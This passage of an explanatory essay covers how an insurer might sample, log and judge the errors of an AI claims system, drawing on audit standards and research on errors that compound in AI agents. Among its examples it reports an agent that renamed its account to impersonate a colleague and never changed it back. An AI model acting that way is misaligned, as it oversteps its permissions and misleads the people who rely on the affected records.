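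3. **Set a limit for the worst-off group.** No group's rate of uncorrected denials may exceed 0.2%, the risk per claim that the panel of members accepted, however low the overall average is.
4. **Search for siblings of every error.** If the system misread the rule for one insulin pump, staff pull every denied claim that involves the same rule and correct all the wrong ones.

A small sample from each group can be enough to catch errors that are heavily concentrated in that group. If the system is wrong about 20% of the chronically ill members' claims, a random sample of 14 of those claims has a 96% chance of containing an error. But the insurer would need 1,500 error-free claims to show that the group's error rate is below 0.2%.

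A per-claim limit still leaves frequent claimants at higher risk. At 0.2%, a member who files 50 claims a year has nearly a 10% chance of an uncorrected denial, ten times the yearly risk the panel had in mind for a typical member. The insurer can't count uncorrected errors for each member, because nobody has noticed them yet, but it can count denials. It could have staff review all of a member's claims after a third denial in one year.

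Finding more errors with the same cause as a sampled error shouldn't change the projected total. Suppose an insurer finds one error in a random sample of 2,000 claims, which projects to 5,000 errors across the year. If staff then find 800 other errors with the same cause, they should correct all 800 but not add them to the sample, because they weren't chosen at random and would inflate the estimate. The insurer shouldn't replace the 5,000 with 800 either, because the sample also represents errors with other causes.

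### Whether a bad group is only bad luck

Anyone who splits the results finely enough will find a group that looks bad by chance. If the insurer compares 100 groups that the system treats equally well, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms and has a 99% chance of at least one.

Combined figures can hide disparities in individual positions, as they did in the pymetrics data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position for a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. They found both in 17.6% of positions for Black applicants and 6.1% for Hispanic applicants.

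They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. The share of flagged positions fell to 10.6% for Black applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Chance could therefore explain most of the apparent problem for Hispanic applicants, but much of the problem for Black applicants, which the overall average had hidden, remained.

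The insurer can guard against false alarms in the same way, and it can also draw a fresh sample from any group that seems to have too many wrong denials. A difference that arose by chance will usually disappear in the new sample. The insurer should still correct every wrong denial it finds, because those members lost money whether or not the difference was due to chance.

Such corrections also make real problems in small groups harder to detect. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. If only 40 of the insurer's members have a certain rare disease, a statistical test is unlikely to show whether the system treats them badly, so staff should check every denial these members receive.

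## Measuring errors that build up over steps and over time

The insurer's tests count each wrong denial once, in the year it happens, but some errors cause further harm. In a task with many steps, a mistake at one step can make later steps wrong too. A mistake that an AI system leaves in a record can mislead anyone who relies on that record, sometimes years later. The insurer needs a different measurement for each of these two problems.

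### The chance of a flawless run

Suppose an AI agent, a system that works through a task in a series of steps, gets each step wrong with probability *p*. If errors are independent, its chance of getting all *k* steps right has the same form as the chance of a clean sample:

(1 − p)^k

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and its chance drops below half after 69 steps. To finish 95% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, it could err on only about one step in 2,000.

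The insurer's 0.5% error rate could have the same problem. If the system takes ten steps to decide an ordinary claim, an error rate of 0.5% per claim is about 0.05% per step. A complicated hospital claim that took 200 steps would then have a 9.5% chance of containing an error, 19 times the rate in the insurer's tests.

The formula gives the chance of no errors, but not the damage errors do. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders and updates a ledger. If it got 99.99% of lines right, it would make two mistakes on average and have a 14% chance of making none. A miscalculated adjustment would spoil a single line, but a mistake that shifted every later line onto the wrong record could spoil thousands. A single score for the finished ledger would not show which kind of mistake had happened.

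### What 20 edits did to a document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up when AI models edit the same document repeatedly. They ran 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography. Every edit comes with an instruction to reverse it, so ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing out a correct answer for each edit.

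After 20 interactions, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. A 25% loss spread evenly over 20 interactions would be about 1.4% per interaction, since 0.986^20 is about 0.75.

The loss was very uneven. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if the document's score drops by at least ten points out of 100. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the total loss for the three leading models. Gemini lost 19 points on average, but 62% of its runs had no critical failure. The other 38% lost roughly 43 points each to critical failures, so few documents had a loss close to the average.

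It would be natural to run one round trip and assume that each later one does the same proportional damage. The table compares that forecast with what happened:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Forecast for 20 | Actual score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
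| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 72% |

The forecast is too pessimistic for all five models, by 7 to 25 points. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder to edit than others, so the harder ones fail early and the easier ones survive. The short test also ranks models poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead.

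Short tests can also miss the worst failures. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a tester who ran one round trip on each of 20 documents would have a 26% chance of seeing none. Twenty full-length runs would almost certainly include at least one. A tester should therefore run tasks at their real length and report the share of runs with a large loss as well as the average. The upper bound for a clean sample also applies to whole runs, so if 50 full-length runs had no critical failures, the bound would be about 6% per run.

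Large, sudden losses should be easier to catch than a steady 1.4% loss. An operator could compare the number of entries and their total value before and after each edit. Counting entries alone wouldn't be enough, because the leading models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it.

The damage was worse in longer documents. Each extra 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. If the insurer had a model revise a long rulebook of covered treatments 20 times a year, one bad revision could corrupt the rule for a common treatment and cause thousands of wrong denials.

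### How far the result applies to real systems

In the main experiment, the models worked without tools and wrote out the whole edited document each time. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models' scores fell by another six points on average. Simon Willison, a software developer, was suspicious of this result. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, he argued that reading a file and writing it all out again is the same risky process with an extra step. An editing tool that changes only the relevant lines leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

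This is a fair objection to the tool experiment, though the models could have made small changes by running code. Laban and colleagues had noted that their setup was basic. The objection matters less for the many people who paste a document into a chatbot and ask for a new version.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that current commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This claim is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurement of how much these measures help, and it sells such systems.

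A round trip covers both an edit and its reversal, so a low score doesn't show which one failed. Some scores may also be too high, because the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a partial edit is easier to undo. Results also varied greatly by field. Python code lost less than 1% on average, but Gemini, the best model, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

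Newer models probably do better. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, with only 16 months between the versions tested. The 25% figure is therefore best read as a result for models from early 2026.

### A year of bookkeeping

Bookkeeping is a natural test of how errors compound, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which had models keep a real software company's books for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

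An error that compounds at 1% a month reaches nearly 13% after 12 months, so the final gap could have built up gradually. But the researchers also saw models behave erratically, recording transactions before they understood the source data, then struggling to correct them and eventually no longer trying.

Those results are now out of date. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (January 2026) described giving Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and payment records from a business with about $20,000 in revenue. Claude produced the accounts in under six minutes, and its closing cash balance of $2,728.70 matched the real one exactly. But Moriarity called the task easy, and a matching cash balance can't show whether each expense is in the right category. Claude also had the whole year's data at once, so it never had to build on a balance it had got wrong months earlier.

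Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a newer and harder test, with 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria, but no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. Each company is frozen at a single month-end, so the benchmark measures consistency but not whether errors carry over from month to month.

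The APEX results also show that the formula for a flawless run can be far off when successes are related. The tasks have about 14 criteria each. If Fable 5 had passed each criterion independently 56.4% of the time, its chance of fully solving a typical task at least once in eight attempts would have been only about 0.3%. It did so on 20.1% of tasks, presumably because some tasks are much easier than others. An operator should use the formula for rough planning and then test complete tasks.

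### Why an early mistake survives

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long data analyses. Among the failures specific to long tasks, the largest category is steps that were correct in themselves but relied on an earlier wrong result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples, such as a missing filter or a wrong customer number in an intermediate table. The agent treats the table as correct in later steps, so the final report can be internally consistent but wrong.

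Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such mistakes through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents reused the wrong information. In 68 runs, they had evidence against it before the failure but acted on that evidence in only seven. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem. None of their responses fully removed the wrong information.

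These figures can't show how often agents correct themselves, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. An agent that noticed its mistake and finished the task would not be in the sample. Even the failed runs contain some signs of successful repair. In 11 of them, human labellers had blamed an earlier step than the one Wang and colleagues identified. In most of those cases, the earlier step was a real error that the agents repaired, and a different error caused the failure. A further limitation is that an AI model did the tracing, and the researchers had not yet measured how well it agreed with people.

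### When checks stop errors from compounding

A reliable check can stop compounding by giving the agent a correct place to restart. If the agent that errs on 1% of steps can check its work only at the end of 100 steps and has to start again after any mistake, it will need about 273 steps on average to produce a flawless result. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only the faulty block, it will need about 111. Accountants similarly compare the books with a bank statement every month, so that a mistake in January doesn't distort the balances through December.

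Restarting helps only if the agent is likely to do better the second time. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. They thought an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have helped in 74% of runs, but they didn't rerun any tasks to test this.

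Checks can also do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it is wrong. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps, which the agent then repairs, but also flags 1% of correct steps, and the agent spoils half of those. The table gives the chance of a flawless run of 100 steps:

| Error rate per step | No check | Check without false alarms | Check with false alarms |
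|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 60% |

The check with false alarms helps the weaker agent but makes the better one much worse, because the better agent makes few real mistakes for the check to catch and does just as much correct work that a false alarm can spoil. A check that helped last year may therefore do harm after the model improves. An operator should measure complete runs with and without the check. The checker should also give the agent evidence, such as the bank balance that doesn't match, instead of just saying that it was wrong.

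### How a $20 error became $100

Accountants have a method for measuring errors that carry over into later years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 every year for a bill it doesn't owe. After five years, its balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes, includes a false debt of $100. The company judged the error immaterial in each of the first four years, and in the fifth it again counts only that year's $20.

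Companies had been using two methods to measure such errors:

- **Rollover** counts the error that arose in the current year's income, which is $20.
- **Iron curtain** counts everything that is wrong on the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100.

The rollover method lets a large error build up from small yearly amounts. SEC staff knew of companies that had let an error grow so large that removing it in a single year would have materially changed that year's income. Some of those companies concluded that the false amount should stay on the balance sheet forever.

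The iron curtain method overlooks the effect of old errors on the current year's income. In another of the staff's examples, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales last year and $50 of next year's sales this year. The balance sheet is wrong by $50 at year-end, but this year's revenue is too low by $60, the $110 left out minus the $50 wrongly included. If the materiality threshold were $55, the error would be immaterial under the iron curtain method but material under the rollover method.

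The staff therefore tell companies to measure an error both ways and to correct the accounts if either result is material.

### Wrong entries in members' files

The insurer needs both measures too. Besides deciding claims, its system writes entries in members' files, such as a diagnosis or a note that a treatment has already been paid for. Suppose it writes 15,000 wrong entries a year that nobody corrects. Suppose also that each wrong entry has a 5% chance every year of causing a wrong denial that costs the member $100. If each year's entries are in the files from the start of that year, the totals are:

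| Year | New wrong entries | Wrong entries in the files | Members' losses that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 45,000 | $225,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 | $300,000 |

The yearly measure is the same in year four as in year one, although members are losing four times as much. If the insurer switched to a flawless system in year five, the yearly measure would fall to zero, but the 60,000 old entries would still cost members $300,000 a year.

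The accumulated measure can also mislead. If staff corrected every file on the last day of year five, it would show no errors, even though the old system had added another 15,000 errors that year and would add as many the next. The measure also falls when members with wrong files leave, although they may take the errors with them to another insurer.

Some wrong entries are eventually removed. If staff removed a quarter of the existing errors each year before the system added its next 15,000, about 41,000 would remain after four years. The total would eventually level off at 60,000, which is the yearly number of new errors divided by the share removed each year. The insurer could therefore halve the eventual total by either halving the number of new errors or doubling the share removed each year.

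The insurer can use the harm that accumulated errors cause to set a limit on them. Each wrong entry costs members an average of $5 a year (5% of $100). If the insurer reserves $150,000 of its $1.5 million working tolerance for denials caused by old entries, it can accept up to 30,000 wrong entries in its files. The current system would reach that limit in two years.

The two measures also need separate samples. A random sample of this year's entries is enough for the yearly figure, but the accumulated figure requires a sample of complete files, including old entries. If each member files five claims a year, the insurer has 2 million members. With at most one error per file, 60,000 wrong entries would affect 3% of members' files, so a random sample of 500 files would include about 15 with an error.

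### Where AI errors stay on the record

Errors can persist in medical records because doctors use old notes to write new ones. Physicians in the Davis pilot signed AI-drafted notes unchanged about 15% of the time. If such a note contains a false diagnosis and a later doctor copies the diagnosis into a referral, the patient will have two documents that appear to confirm each other. False citations can spread in the same way, until several papers rely on a source that doesn't exist. A shared reference source could become useless if enough such errors collected in it.

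Faulty code can also stay in use for years if nothing triggers the fault. But programmers can test code by running it, which isn't possible with a patient's history.

Old records can also mislead AI systems. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) measured what happened when language models inherited outdated notes from earlier work. Without a current note for comparison, every model tended to follow the outdated conclusion, with reliance scores from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is complete reliance. Their accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The stronger models resisted the outdated note when they also had a current one supported by evidence. The strongest had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models may behave differently.

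An agent can also leave errors in systems that other people use. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have fixed the account, so anyone measuring the damage would have had to check the company's records as well as the agent's work.

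### Why a late correction can be disruptive

Removing an old error all at once can create a new one. If the company in the SEC's example cancels the whole false $100 debt in year five, that year's expenses fall by $100. Only $20 of the error arose that year, so expenses are $80 too low. If $80 is material, the SEC staff tell the company to correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years. The company can do this the next time it publishes those figures and doesn't have to amend its old reports.

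The insurer would have the same problem if it corrected 60,000 entries in year four and reported them all as that year's errors. The system would appear to make four times as many errors as it did. The insurer could avoid this by keeping a log of uncorrected errors that records the year each one arose.

Corrections also affect decisions that people have already made. Some of the wrong entries will have helped members, for instance by listing a condition that entitled them to a treatment. If the insurer deletes such an entry, a member halfway through the treatment may lose coverage. Other members will have paid bills they didn't owe, and the deadline for appealing may have passed. The insurer should decide in advance to cover the rest of any treatment already under way, and to refund the wrongly paid bills even after the deadline.

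Correcting the entries is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Having staff review all 2 million files at $5 each would cost $10 million, more than 30 times what the wrong entries cost members in year four. If 1% of the corrections were wrong, they would add 600 new errors. A cheaper approach would be to look for entries with a shared cause and start with the members who have claims pending. Staff should also mark each old entry as replaced, with the date and the evidence, because copies may remain in referrals and in other companies' systems.

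## Recording errors after release and judging the total

Once the system is in use, the insurer must track what members are losing, correct what it can and decide whether the rest is acceptable. Auditors do much the same at the end of an audit. Their procedure is in *AS 2810* (2010), from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of listed US companies, and in the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISA 450. The two agree on nearly every step.

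### Which errors belong in the log

Auditors record every misstatement they find unless it is clearly trivial, and when in doubt, they record it. They may set an amount below which they don't record misstatements. Under the PCAOB's standard, that amount must be so low that the omitted misstatements could not be material even in combination, allowing for possible undetected ones.

Auditors often set the amount below which they leave errors unrecorded at up to 5% of overall materiality. For the insurer, 5% of the $2 million overall tolerance would be $100,000, so it could leave every $100 denial out of its log, however many there were. The auditors' figure works because an audit usually turns up fairly few misstatements, whereas the insurer expects thousands of errors.

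The insurer should instead multiply any proposed cut-off by the number of claims that could contain the error. If the system underpaid all 10 million claims by a dollar each, members would lose $10 million, so a dollar is not clearly trivial. Rounding errors of less than ten cents that affect at most 1% of claims would cost members no more than $10,000 in total, so the insurer could safely leave those out.

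An error can also be serious because of its nature. A letter that reveals a member's diagnosis to a relative belongs in the log even if it costs nobody any money. The Financial Reporting Council accepts that auditors can't add up such errors the way they add up amounts, but still requires them to judge these errors together with the rest. Forty such letters in a year would suggest a careless process, even without a dollar total.

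Reviewers also need a rule for claims on which competent people disagree. Under the PCAOB's standard, an estimate within the reasonable range is ordinarily not a misstatement. If an estimate falls outside that range, the misstatement is the difference between the estimate and the nearest reasonable figure. Suppose competent reviewers would pay between $300 and $400 for a course of physiotherapy. A payment of $320 is correct, and a payment of $250 is an error of $50.

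A system could exploit this rule by paying exactly $300 every time, which would never count as an error. If the typical reviewer would pay $350, members would lose $1 million over 20,000 such claims. The PCAOB tells auditors to look for this kind of bias when every estimate is reasonable but they all lean in the same direction. The insurer should likewise record how far above or below the middle of the range its borderline decisions fall on average.

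### A year of the insurer's log

Suppose the insurer has improved its model as planned. Over the next year it checks a random sample of 20,000 claims whose appeal deadline has passed, at a cost of $100,000. Each sampled claim represents 500 claims, so each error in the sample projects to 500 uncorrected denials, or $50,000. The reviewers find 30 errors:

| Cause | Errors in sample | Projected denials | Projected loss | Insurer's response | Projected loss left |
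|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model applied an expired exclusion to scans | 12 | 6,000 | $600,000 | Found and refunded them all | $0 |
| Model treated two visits on one day as a duplicate | 6 | 3,000 | $300,000 | Found and refunded them all | $0 |
| Model misread handwritten notes | 7 | 3,500 | $350,000 | Repaired the fault, but a full search cost too much | $350,000 |
| No common cause found | 5 | 2,500 | $250,000 | Refunded the sampled claims | $250,000 |
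| Total | 30 | 15,000 | $1,500,000 | | $600,000 |

The log has to include the projected total. The 30 denials that reviewers found cost members only $3,000, so an insurer that logged only that figure would understate the loss by a factor of 500. For the same reason, the PCAOB requires auditors to record their best estimate of the total misstatement in whatever they tested.

The PCAOB doesn't let auditors assume that any error is isolated, and the Financial Reporting Council lists a failed control or a widely used wrong assumption as signs that there are more. So although the first scan error looked like a single mistake over a $100 bill, the reviewer checked the policy, saw that the exclusion had expired in January, and had staff search for every scan the model had denied because of it. The PCAOB also has auditors reconsider which areas are risky. If the insurer had been testing fewer scans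 because it trusted the model with them, it should now test more.

### When the total nears the limit

Both standards call for action when the recorded total approaches materiality, because undetected errors could take the actual total over the limit. The PCAOB has auditors either test further or make sure management corrects enough errors.

The insurer's projected loss of $1.5 million equals its working tolerance, and the upper bound is about $2.03 million. If the insurer doubled the sample and found errors at the same rate, the bound would fall only to about $1.86 million. Further testing is useful when the projected loss is well below the limit and only the bound exceeds it. In this case the insurer has to correct errors.

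The insurer could also have acted sooner. If the first 10,000 claims, checked by the end of June, contained 15 errors, the projected loss for the half-year was already $750,000. The insurer should add up its log every month and start looking for causes as soon as the total is on course to reach the limit.

Auditors report the misstatements to managers with the authority to act and ask them to correct the accounts. Under the British standard, managers who refuse must explain why. Auditors also ask managers to confirm in writing, with a list attached, that they believe the uncorrected misstatements are immaterial. At the insurer, the head of claims would sign this confirmation for the $350,000 in misread notes.

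The reason in that case is cost. The insurer would spend $600,000 on having staff reread 120,000 denials, at $5 each, to return $350,000 to members. The SEC's staff make a similar allowance for company records, quoting a former chairman's view that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". They add that leaving an error in place is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it is quick and cheap. The duplicate-visit fault was cheap to correct, because staff had to check only 10,000 denials, for $50,000, to return $300,000.

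The PCAOB also treats selective correction as a sign of bias, such as when managers correct errors that understated profits but leave those that overstated them. An insurer that recovers mistaken payments within a week but takes six months to reimburse wrongly denied claims is doing something similar. To make this pattern visible, the log should record when the insurer found and corrected each error.

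### Judging what remains

After managers have examined an account and corrected it, the Financial Reporting Council requires auditors to check again for remaining misstatements. The insurer can't reuse its first sample for this check. If staff had repaired every fault they found in the sample, those 20,000 claims would contain no errors, but the other claims could still contain errors from causes that didn't show up in the sample.

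The insurer therefore draws another 20,000 of the year's claims and finds 14 uncorrected denials. The projected loss is $700,000, slightly more than the $600,000 left in the log. Its upper bound is about $1.09 million, below the working tolerance of $1.5 million, so the system meets the standard for members' financial losses.

Before reaching a conclusion, auditors check that the threshold still suits the company's actual results. If the insurer had decided only 5 million claims that year, its separate limit of 0.2% of claims would have allowed just $1 million in losses, so it would have had to judge the system against $1 million instead of $2 million. Auditors also consider errors from earlier years, which the insurer counts by sampling members' files.

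The British standard requires auditors to document the amount below which errors were clearly trivial, every error they recorded and whether management corrected it, and their conclusion and the reasons for it. With such a record, a regulator or members' representative who disagrees with the insurer can identify the entry or assumption they dispute.

### Why complaints can't replace a random sample

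Collecting complaints takes less work than reviewing a sample, because members find the errors themselves. But members complain much more about some errors than others. Suppose one fault wrongly denies 200 operations at $1,000 each, and half of those members complain. Another wrongly denies 8,000 laboratory tests at $50 each, and 1% complain. The insurer receives 100 complaints about operations and 80 about tests. Once it has corrected those cases, the first fault still costs members $100,000 and the second $396,000.

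Most people never appeal. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. The number of complaints can also double after a news story even if the error rate hasn't changed. Complaints are still a good way to find rare, serious errors that a sample would miss. The insurer should log and correct these errors, but it shouldn't use the number of complaints to estimate a total.

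Social media platforms have measured live use by random sampling for years. In 2021 YouTube began publishing the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Its reviewers estimate this share from a sample. For the last quarter of 2020 it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 1.6 to 1.8 million of every billion views. Because YouTube counts views, a rule-breaking video raises the rate more the more often people watch it. But the rate gives every view the same weight, however harmful the video, and it can change when YouTube rewrites its rules.

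AI companies have published a few comparable figures. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the model with web search on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses when the model reasoned before answering, and in 11.6% when it did not. The rates for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 22% and 20.6%. An AI model graded the responses, and its judgments matched those of human checkers on only 75% of claims.

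In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people still getting bad answers would be very different in each case. Over the six months that Rohlfs and colleagues described, MagicSchool's graders flagged 5.6% of their live checks, but a second model rejected nearly all of those flags. None of these figures alone is enough to estimate total harm.

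### Whether wrong approvals can cancel wrong denials

The insurer's first sample also contained 24 wrong approvals, which project to 12,000 payments, worth $1.2 million, that the insurer did not owe. A manager could use netting, which means subtracting this amount from the $1.5 million in wrong denials, to report a net error of only $300,000.

The SEC's staff reject offsetting material errors against each other. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. The Financial Reporting Council allows auditors to offset some smaller errors within the same account or class of transactions, once they have considered whether there are more errors to find.

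The best argument for netting is that members pay for each other's claims through their premiums. As a group, they lost $1.5 million they were owed and received $1.2 million they weren't owed. A member who doesn't know which kind of error to expect might regard the two as roughly balanced. The net figure is also right for some purposes, such as forecasting what the insurer will pay in claims.

However, the argument from premiums would excuse even $100 million in wrong denials. If premiums exactly covered claims, each wrong denial would save the other members as much as it cost the person denied, so the group would lose nothing. The harm is to the particular people denied, and overpaying someone else does not reimburse them. Netting would also allow the insurer to improve its result by making more mistakes, since another $300,000 in wrong approvals would reduce the net error to zero.

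Netting is reasonable when both errors affect the same person at the same time. If the system underpays a member by $40 for an X-ray and overpays them by $40 for bandages on the same bill, the member has lost nothing. The insurer should still log both errors, because the next member's bill may include only an X-ray.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to ask why nobody found offsetting errors earlier if managers find them only after the auditor has presented a list of misstatements. If the insurer's managers started looking for wrong approvals only when wrong denials reached the limit, a reviewer should ask them the same question. The log should keep separate totals for wrong approvals and wrong denials, each with its own limit.

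### Small errors that matter anyway

The SEC's staff list circumstances in which a misstatement may be material even though the amount is small. Several of them have close counterparts in the insurer's log:

| Circumstance in company accounts | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|
| The error hides a trend | The rate of uncorrected denials rises from 0.10% to 0.20% over four quarters, but the average for the year is 0.15% |
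| It breaks a legal duty | The system leaves the appeal deadline out of 2,000 denial letters |
| It affects an important segment | Wrong denials are concentrated in a small plan for retired people that the insurer intends to expand |
| It turns a loss into a profit | Staff reclassify 300 of 15,200 wrong denials as "disputed", which brings the total below 15,000 |
| It increases managers' pay | The head of claims earns a bonus because of the same 300 denials |

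In the first example, the yearly average just meets the limit, but errors at the fourth-quarter rate would cost members $2 million over the next year. In the second, the missing deadline causes no loss by itself, but members who don't know the deadline are less likely to appeal in time, so more wrong denials will stay uncorrected.

The staff also consider how precisely a company can measure the item. People can reasonably disagree about whether a treatment was medically necessary, but they can look up the date a member's coverage began. The insurer should therefore tolerate fewer mistakes about dates.

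A determined reviewer could make almost any error fit one of these descriptions. The Financial Reporting Council notes that fitting one does not necessarily make a misstatement material. The reviewer should explain how the error would change somebody's decision. For example, a regulator would probably want to know about the missing deadlines, even in a year when members' losses were low.

### Spending the tolerance on purpose

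Suppose a cheaper model would save the insurer $200,000 a year but leave another 3,000 wrong denials uncorrected, costing members $300,000. If a sample of 20,000 contained 20 errors instead of 14, the upper bound would be about $1.45 million and the system would still pass. A manager might conclude that the insurer is free to use the rest of its tolerance.

Companies used to reason this way about their accounts. Grant, DePree and Grant (2000), in *Earnings Management and the Abuse of Materiality*, quote Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, on this practice. He said that companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them too small to matter. Levitt asked why, if the errors did not matter, the companies "work so hard to create these errors".

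The article describes how W. R. Grace hid surplus profits from one unit in a reserve during good periods and used them to raise reported earnings in lean ones. By 1991 its auditors had identified the practice and expected the reserve to reach $23 million by the end of the year. They proposed reversing it. When management refused, the auditors applied a loose materiality standard and approved the accounts anyway. The SEC sued the company in 1998.

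The SEC's staff hold that a company may not make intentional misstatements, even immaterial ones, and that doing so can be illegal. In their view, intent doesn't by itself make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, since managers presumably expected the altered figures to influence investors. But the staff generally don't treat small mistakes that arise in routine processing as a breach of the duty to keep accurate records.

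One reply is that anyone who sets a tolerance knowingly accepts some errors. The insurer decided not to review another 200,000 denials, knowing that about 5,000 more members would lose money as a result.

Software engineers go further and treat their tolerance for failure as a budget. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, gives a service with a 99.9% availability target an "error budget" of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Developers may use this budget to release new features quickly, but if they use it up, they have to stop most releases until the service is reliable enough again. Chubby, an internal service that other Google systems depend on, failed so rarely that teams began to assume it never would. If Chubby has done better than its target in a quarter, the engineers deliberately take it offline for a while to expose systems that can't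 cope without it.

This reply shows that knowingly causing errors is not always wrong. An error budget also has an advantage over an informal tolerance, because everyone knows in advance what will happen when it runs out. But Google's users generally benefit from the new features and from systems that survive a failure, and many can try again after a few minutes. A member whose claim the insurer wrongly denied gets nothing in return for the lost $100, and the loss remains when a new budget period begins.

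The insurer can distinguish the two cases by counting members' losses as its own. The extra review would have cost twice as much as it saved. The cheaper model fails this test because it saves $200,000 but costs members $300,000. If it saved $400,000, it would pass, but the insurer would keep all the savings and members would bear all the losses. In that case, the insurer should ask the panel of members before switching, perhaps offering to pass on the savings through lower premiums. It should also log the 3,000 extra denials as a deliberate choice, with the name of the person who approved it.

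### What happens when the system grows

A rate that was acceptable when the insurer chose it can become too high as the business grows. At 50 million claims a year, a rate of 0.15% would mean 75,000 uncorrected denials, costing members $7.5 million. To keep losses at $1.5 million, the insurer would have to reduce the rate to 0.03%, and confirming that lower rate would take a larger test.

| | 10 million claims | 50 million claims, same rate | 50 million claims, same total |
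|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of uncorrected denials | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Uncorrected denials a year | 15,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Members' losses | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Clean claims needed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

As claims increase, the insurer has to correct more wrongful denials just to keep the uncorrected rate at 0.15%. The improved model wrongly denies 37,500 of 10 million claims, and the insurer corrects 22,500 of those. At 50 million claims, the model would wrongly deny 187,500. If the insurer hired no more reviewers and corrections stayed at 22,500, 165,000 denials would remain uncorrected and members would lose $16.5 million.

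The SEC's staff describe a similar problem in accounting, where an industry adopts a practice that breaks the rules while the transactions are few and the effects inconsequential, and keeps it as the transactions multiply. Some companies argued that they should be allowed to continue such practices, but the staff disagreed. The insurer's cut-off for clearly trivial errors could become outdated in the same way. Underpaying every claim by one cent costs members $100,000 at 10 million claims, but at 50 million it costs them $500,000, a third of the working tolerance.

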